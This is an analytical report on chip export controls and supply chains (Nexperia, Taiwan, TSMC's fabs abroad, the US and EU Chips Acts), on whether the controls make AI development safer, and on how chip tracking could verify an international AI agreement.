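Every export restriction encourages buyers to find other suppliers. After China withheld rare earths from Japan in 2010, Japan financed the Australian producer Lynas and reduced its dependence on China from about 90% to about 60%, but this took roughly a decade. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a large stake in MP Materials, an American producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price. Heavy rare earths, such as dysprosium and terbium, are the hardest metals to replace because few refineries outside China can separate them.

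### Nexperia and the carmakers

Nexperia makes diodes and simple transistors that cost a few cents each, and a modern car contains hundreds of them. It makes wafers mainly in Hamburg and Manchester and sends about 70% of its chips to China for packaging. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, bought it in stages from 2018.

On 30 September 2025, a day after BIS issued the affiliates rule, the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take powers over Nexperia's main decisions. It said it feared that the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving technology and production out of Europe. An Amsterdam court suspended Zhang soon afterwards. Court papers showed that American officials had warned the Dutch in June that Nexperia might need a new chief executive to obtain an exemption from the rule.

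China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico that month and later estimated the cost of the shortage at about 150 billion yen (roughly $1 billion). Volkswagen and other carmakers looked for replacements. Other companies make similar parts, but carmakers have to test each part before they can use it.

Beijing began to exempt chips for civilian use in November, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November, seven weeks after issuing it. China forced this retreat by withholding chips worth a few cents each, and Europe could not have forced one as quickly by withholding scanners.

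Nexperia has nevertheless stayed divided. The court's restrictions on Wingtech remain in force, and Nexperia's Dutch side has stopped supplying wafers to the Chinese plants, according to Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026). Wingtech's revenue fell by 94% in the first half of 2026, but the dispute caused only part of the drop, because Wingtech had also been selling its business of assembling phones and other devices.

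Wingtech and Nexperia are now suing each other. Wingtech wants 8 billion yuan in damages (Zhang, 2026, *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia*). Nexperia wants $2 billion and accuses Wingtech of building a rival supply chain in China (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). In November 2026 the Amsterdam court imposed further restrictions on Wingtech, with penalties of up to €300 million, according to *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (Global Times, 2026). Wingtech says the ruling has no effect in China. If it can keep the plants there running on Chinese wafers, Europe will have less influence over them.

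### The dependence on Taiwan

The Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated that Taiwan had 69% of the world's capacity for logic chips below 10 nm in 2022, and South Korea the other 31%. People often quote their estimate for 2019, which was 92% for Taiwan. Taiwan's share of AI accelerators designed outside China is probably closer to 92%, because TSMC makes nearly all of them.

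China could stop Taiwan's fabs without damaging them by blockading the island. Taiwan imports more than 95% of its energy and generates nearly half of its electricity from natural gas, but its rules require only about 11 days' supply of gas. A blockade that kept out gas tankers could force power cuts within weeks, and it could also stop deliveries of chemicals and spare parts.

Estimates of the damage differ because they count different things. In 2022 the research firm Rhodium Group found that a blockade would put well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, a figure that leaves out many indirect effects. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a blockade would reduce world output by 5%, or about $5 trillion, in the first year, and that a war would reduce it by about $10 trillion. Both estimates predate most of the boom in AI spending, so a shortage of accelerators would cause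 larger losses now.

Bloomberg estimated that a blockade would also reduce China's output by nearly 9%, compared with about 3% for the United States. Export controls have slightly weakened this deterrent, because China can no longer legally buy many of the chips that a blockade would cut off.

### TSMC's fabs abroad

TSMC is spreading some of its production beyond Taiwan, but more slowly than its investment announcements suggest. In March 2025 it raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion, for six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre.

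| Site | Process | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first fab | 4 nm | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Arizona, second fab | 3 nm | In January 2026 TSMC planned volume production for the second half of 2027 |
| Arizona, third fab | 2 nm and A16 | Construction began in April 2025 |
| Kumamoto, Japan, first fab | 28 nm to 12 nm | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Kumamoto, second fab | 3 nm, according to press reports in February 2026 | Construction began in 2025 |
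| Dresden, Germany | 28 nm to 12 nm | Production planned for late 2027 |

TSMC planned the first Arizona fab for about 20,000 wafers a month. If the fab made only accelerators, that would be enough for about 5 million a year, assuming 60 large dies per wafer, 70% of them usable, and two dies per accelerator (20,000 × 12 × 60 × 0.7 / 2). Nvidia's first Blackwell wafer from Arizona came out in October 2025.

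However, TSMC cannot yet finish these accelerators in Arizona, because it still does its advanced packaging in Taiwan. Until TSMC or Amkor opens a suitable plant there, a blockade of Taiwan would stop the chips at that step. Intel's packaging plant in New Mexico could take some of the work, but engineers would have to redesign the packages. The memory would still have to come from South Korea, and a war could disrupt shipping from there too.

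The Japanese and German fabs protect other industries. The German fab, in Dresden, will make chips for cars and machinery. TSMC owns 70% of it, and Bosch, Infineon and NXP own 10% each. Taiwan's government wants TSMC's foreign fabs to stay at least a generation behind its fabs in Taiwan, partly because the government believes the world's dependence on Taiwan helps protect the island.

### What the American CHIPS Act achieved

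The CHIPS Act provided $39 billion in subsidies for factories, about $11 billion for research, and a 25% tax credit, which Congress later raised to 35%. By January 2025 the Commerce Department had signed awards worth more than $30 billion. Besides Intel, the largest recipients were TSMC with $6.6 billion, Micron with about $6.2 billion and Samsung with $4.7 billion.

The United States made almost no logic chips below 10 nm in 2022. TSMC and Intel now make them in Arizona. The Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group forecast in 2024 that the country would have 28% of the world's capacity for such chips by 2032, while Taiwan's share would fall to 47%.

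The grants are only part of the reason chipmakers are building fabs in the United States. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020, two years before the CHIPS Act, and made its largest commitment under the threat of tariffs. The tax credit is also worth more than most grants. On a $20 billion fab it is worth $7 billion, more than TSMC's entire grant award.

AMD's Lisa Su said in July 2025 that chips from TSMC's Arizona fab cost between 5% and 20% more than the same chips from Taiwan. That is a modest extra cost for protection against a blockade of Taiwan, since the processor dies are only part of an accelerator's cost.

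### Europe's 20% target and its successor

The EU adopted its Chips Act in 2023 to help double Europe's share of the world chip market to 20% by 2030. In *The EU’s strategy for microchips* (2025), the European Court of Auditors called the target overly ambitious and found that the EU was highly unlikely to reach it. The Commission forecast that Europe's share would rise from 9.8% in 2022 to 11.7% in 2030.

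The auditors blamed the Commission's limited powers and resources. They counted €86 billion of expected funding for 2021 to 2027, but the EU directly managed only about 5% of it. National governments and companies decided how to spend the rest. According to EUbusiness's summary of the report, the money went to a few large projects, so the failure of one could affect the whole industry. Intel soon cancelled its Magdeburg fabs, the kind of failure the auditors had warned about.

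The target was also a poor measure of security. The Commission's figure for Europe's current share counts only the revenue of companies headquartered in the EU, so TSMC's plant in Dresden would add little to it. Europe's share also depends on sales of AI chips elsewhere. According to European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026), the world chip market should grow from $796 billion in 2025 to more than $1.9 trillion in 2027. If European companies doubled their sales in those two years, their share would still fall.

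The act did produce some factories. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) reports more than €52 billion in public and private commitments to production sites, and five pilot lines for research. But the EU still depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for chips below 5 nm.

The proposal, known as Chips Act 2.0, would replace the 2023 act. It would use public purchasing to create demand for European chips and set up a platform for companies to share information about shortages. It also includes plans for a European fab that combines a leading-edge process with advanced packaging and starts pilot production between 2030 and 2033. By then, TSMC should be making chips on processes much more advanced than 2 nm. The European fab could supply military and government users in a crisis, but it is unlikely to make AI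 chips at a competitive price.

Bruegel's *Revamping Europe's chips strategy* argues that Europe should build on the products that others cannot do without, such as ASML's scanners and Zeiss's optics, rather than try to copy the whole supply chain. This would cost less than building new leading-edge fabs and would start from companies that already lead the world. But ASML has been indispensable for years, and the Netherlands has still given way to American pressure.

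Schenk and the Centre for Future Generations' *Securing chip access through strategic indispensability* therefore both recommend that the EU coordinate export controls as well. The Centre also proposes a prepared list of countermeasures and a fund for companies that lose sales. Joint decisions would spread the losses from retaliation, but would also give a say to countries with more to lose elsewhere. Germany, for example, might hesitate to protect ASML's sales if Washington threatened tariffs on German cars.

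## Do the controls make AI development safer?

The controls have probably delayed Chinese AI by a few months, and the delay could approach a year as the chip shortage grows. Whether this makes AI safer depends on what American developers do with the time, and no rule requires them to use it for safety. The short chip supply chain could also help governments verify an agreement on AI, but it would help less once China can make advanced chips on its own.

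Safety here means preventing people from misusing AI, for example to make biological weapons, and preventing AI systems from pursuing aims their developers never intended.

### The lead-time argument

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained his case for controls to ChinaTalk in February 2025. He argued that if the United States and China were level, both would keep pushing ahead because of the technology's economic and military value. A country two years ahead could use six months of that lead to make its systems safe and still be ahead. It can gain a lead by developing faster or by holding back its rival. Developing faster leaves less time to be careful, so Amodei favours export controls, though he conceded that the approach "may be futile".

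By 2026 Amodei was more confident. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called the controls a major cause of the American lead and backed the MATCH and AI OVERWATCH Acts. He wants democracies to share chips and chipmaking machines with one another and deny them to adversaries. His company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese developers, so it would also gain commercially from such a policy.

The argument that export controls make AI development safer requires three things to be true, and critics dispute all of them: the controls preserve a lead, the lead gives its holder time, and the holder uses that time for safety.

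### Do the controls preserve a lead?

David Feith, a former Trump administration official, argues that compute will probably decide the AI competition and that China's best chips are falling further behind, largely because of the controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) replies that controls alone will largely fail to slow China, because smugglers get around them and developers can also improve their models with better algorithms.

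*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) draws a similar lesson from CoCom, the system through which Western countries restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. CoCom's controls expanded over time, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and the Soviet Union still obtained key technologies. But Soviet engineers could learn a great deal from a single smuggled machine, while a Chinese AI company needs very large numbers of accelerators. Amodei expected smugglers to obtain tens of thousands of chips but thought the controls could stop a company from getting a million. The estimate of about 450,000 smuggled H100 equivalents for all of China is consistent with that.

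We can roughly estimate how long the controls delay Chinese developers if we assume again that better chips and algorithms together multiply a developer's effective compute by 7.5 each year. If the controls have cut Chinese compute by 30%, the delay is about two months (ln (1/0.7) / ln 7.5 ≈ 0.18 years). If they eventually cut it by 80%, the delay would be about ten months.

The whole American lead also looks shorter than the two years in Amodei's example. On Epoch AI's hacking index, the best Chinese open model was six to seven months behind the best released American ones. Amodei proposed spending a quarter of the lead on safety, which would be less than two months.

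The timing of powerful AI also matters. Amodei thought China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but expected the critical period for AI to come by 2030 at the latest. ICLE, an American law and economics centre, notes that his case depends on powerful AI arriving soon. A Brookings article argues that looser controls may be right if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is not imminent. Recent progress supports Amodei's AI timeline, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

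### Does a lead give its holder time?

Even if American companies have a lead over China, they still compete with each other. If Anthropic paused for six months, OpenAI or Google could overtake it. Amodei argues that one law could bind all of them, whereas no authority can bind both the United States and China. In 2026 he was still asking for such a law, which would require independent tests of the most powerful models and let the government block dangerous ones.

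Another objection is that one country's attempt to stay ahead makes the other speed up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds little public sign that China is racing to build superintelligence, but warns that it might start if it believed the United States was doing so. A race would leave less time for safety research and encourage secrecy. Spies might steal the leader's advances. In a crisis, a government might attack before its rival gained a decisive advantage, although Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would attack a nuclear power over research that looked harmless.

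Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, blames the controls more directly in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025). He argues that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes their chips. He also writes that American policy has blocked progress towards an international safety regime and will continue to.

Later events suggest that he overstated this last point. The two governments agreed in May 2026 to begin a new round of AI safety talks, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In November Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that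 military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Commerce Department had announced new chip restrictions only three days earlier.

These steps are modest, and neither government has announced limits on the models it may build. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes continuing mistrust between them. The controls are not the only obstacle to cooperation. At the November summit, Xi called for coordination on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

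### Will the holder spend the time on safety?

The safety claim is the weakest part of the argument for the controls. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed that the United States "cash in" part of its lead when AI became most dangerous. Rendall and colleagues object that the Trump administration wants dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. They add that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home.

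An American lead should at least weaken the claim that safety rules would let China win. Amodei accepts that claim, which is partly why he wants a larger lead. But technology companies can always say that a lead is too small to risk. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how they have used the story of a race to argue for lighter regulation, even though the United States is ahead.

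Developers have sometimes held back models. In April 2026 Anthropic, worried about hacking, gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. It released a comparable model with safeguards two months later. Nothing suggests that it waited because China was far enough behind. California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws, but disclosing safety procedures takes a developer little time, so developers could comply even with hardly any lead over China.

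### What advanced chips add to military power

The military argument for controls is that the United States is safer if its rivals' armed forces have worse AI, whether or not anyone slows down AI development. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He imagines tens of millions of AI "geniuses" working on strategy, drones, weapons research and intelligence. Running that many would take an enormous number of chips, so controls could make a real difference, but most present military uses need far fewer chips.

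A drone that recognises targets has little power to spare, so it needs a small chip. Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin, a module for robots, uses at most 60 watts and has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 1,100, below the lowest export limit for accelerators. Designing nuclear weapons does not require leading-edge chips either. The United States last tested a warhead in 1992, when the best supercomputers were hundreds of times slower than one H100 at the high-precision arithmetic used in physics. Simulating new designs without tests takes much more compute, but China already has very fast supercomputers built with Chinese chips.

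Intelligence agencies need more chips because they handle so much material. Suppose an agency wants an AI model to read a billion messages a day, each 500 tokens long. If the model uses 30 billion parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter, it needs:

2 × (30 × 10⁹) × 500 × 10⁹ = 3 × 10²² operations a day

About 1,200 H100s could do that at 30% of their peak speed. That is less than 0.05% of the compute available to Chinese companies.

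The best models matter more for hacking, because they can find flaws that weaker ones miss. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reported. But CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that American hackers owe their advantage to skill more than to tools, and that at least four other countries have similar or nearly similar capabilities.

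Triolo also disputes the military case for the controls, arguing that China's leading AI developers are civilian companies with little or no connection to the armed forces. The Pentagon disagrees about some of them, including Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. Even if the Pentagon is right, China has well over a million accelerators, and the controls cannot keep a few thousand of them from its military. They can limit how many AI agents the military runs at once and how quickly Chinese developers produce the models it uses.

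### Why chips could help verify an agreement

If two governments agreed to limit AI, each would want to know whether the other was cheating. Software is easy to copy and hide, but training a leading model takes many thousands of accelerators. Only a few companies make these chips, their memory and the machines that print them, so inspectors could watch a fairly small number of factories and follow the chips from there.

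*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests putting cameras and inspectors in fabs, auditing their inventories and recording every transfer of chips along the supply chain. Countries in an agreement could also share export controls, with an international authority issuing the licences. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that members withhold the best chips from any country that sets itself up as an unregulated "compute haven".

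Present export controls do little to make AI development safer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls assume governments can check how buyers use chips and detect diversion, but provide no means of doing either. Location checks would help detect diversion but not misuse, because a chip at its approved location could still be used to train a forbidden model.

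### One proposal, and what inspectors could miss

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a full draft of a treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a tenth of what Meituan's LongCat 2.0 needed. Owners of clusters more powerful than 16 H100s would have to declare them and accept continuous inspection of how they were used.

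People could still run existing AI services, so inspectors would have to distinguish that work from training. The draft would let inspectors use devices on the chips, including ones that could disable a chip remotely if its owner refused checks. It would also allow limits on numerical precision, since AI typically uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer while much scientific work needs 64. The draft compares this oversight with that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already uses round-the-clock surveillance at nuclear sites.

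The table combines these checks with the factory inspections described in *Mechanisms to Verify*.

| Place | What inspectors could count | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fabs and packaging plants | Wafers, working dies, HBM stacks, finished accelerators | Good dies that the fab reports as scrap |
| Shipments | Chips at each change of owner | Chips sold or smuggled before the agreement |
| Declared data centres | Installed chips and their total use | Forbidden training disguised as permitted work |
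| Other buildings | Large power supplies and cooling units | Small clusters |

Small errors in a fab's reported yield could hide many chips. A fab that processes 20,000 wafers a month, with 60 large dies on each, makes 1.2 million dies a month. If 70% of them work but the fab reports 69%, it can hide 12,000 working dies a month, enough for 6,000 accelerators with two dies each. These accelerators would also need 48,000 HBM stacks, at eight each, so inspectors at the memory makers would have a second chance to notice.

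Chips already in circulation are a larger problem. At 40% of their peak speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so clusters below the limit are fairly harmless on their own. A thousand H100s would need a month and about 1.5 megawatts, which an ordinary industrial site can supply. Estimates of how many chips smugglers have taken to China differ by hundreds of thousands.

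A fixed limit would also weaken over time. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, then after four years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 81 times as much compute today. The treaty's members would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research on algorithms, which would be much harder to monitor than chips.

### Verification or leverage?

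The controls encourage China to build its own supply chain, which would make its chips harder for outsiders to count. About half of the compute available to Chinese companies in spring 2026 came from legal imports or rented data centres abroad, and foreign companies have records of those sales and rentals. The rest came from smuggled chips and Chinese-designed ones. Huawei's output is growing and Nvidia has stopped its licensed sales, so the share with foreign records will probably shrink unless Chinese companies rent much more abroad.

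If China made its own chips, other countries could no longer check its declarations against their own sales records or punish cheating by withholding chips. China could still admit inspectors to its fabs, which are large and hard to hide. Controls are responsible for only part of China's shift to domestic chips, because it was already trying to replace foreign suppliers.

However, the shortage gives China a reason to negotiate if Washington offers relief in return. More H200s may not be enough. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, argues that Chinese officials would accept weaker chips for a time to avoid permanent dependence on the United States, and Bessent himself noted a "paucity of orders". Access to HBM or immersion scanners might interest Beijing more, since Chinese companies have stockpiled both. But both would also help China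 make more of its own chips, which inspectors would then have to count.

China would also need to believe that the relief would last. The US government has repeatedly reversed its policy on chip sales, and the defence bill would limit what the president could offer. The government has already eased some controls in exchange for rare-earth exports and a share of chip revenue, but it has not publicly offered to do the same for inspections of AI chips.
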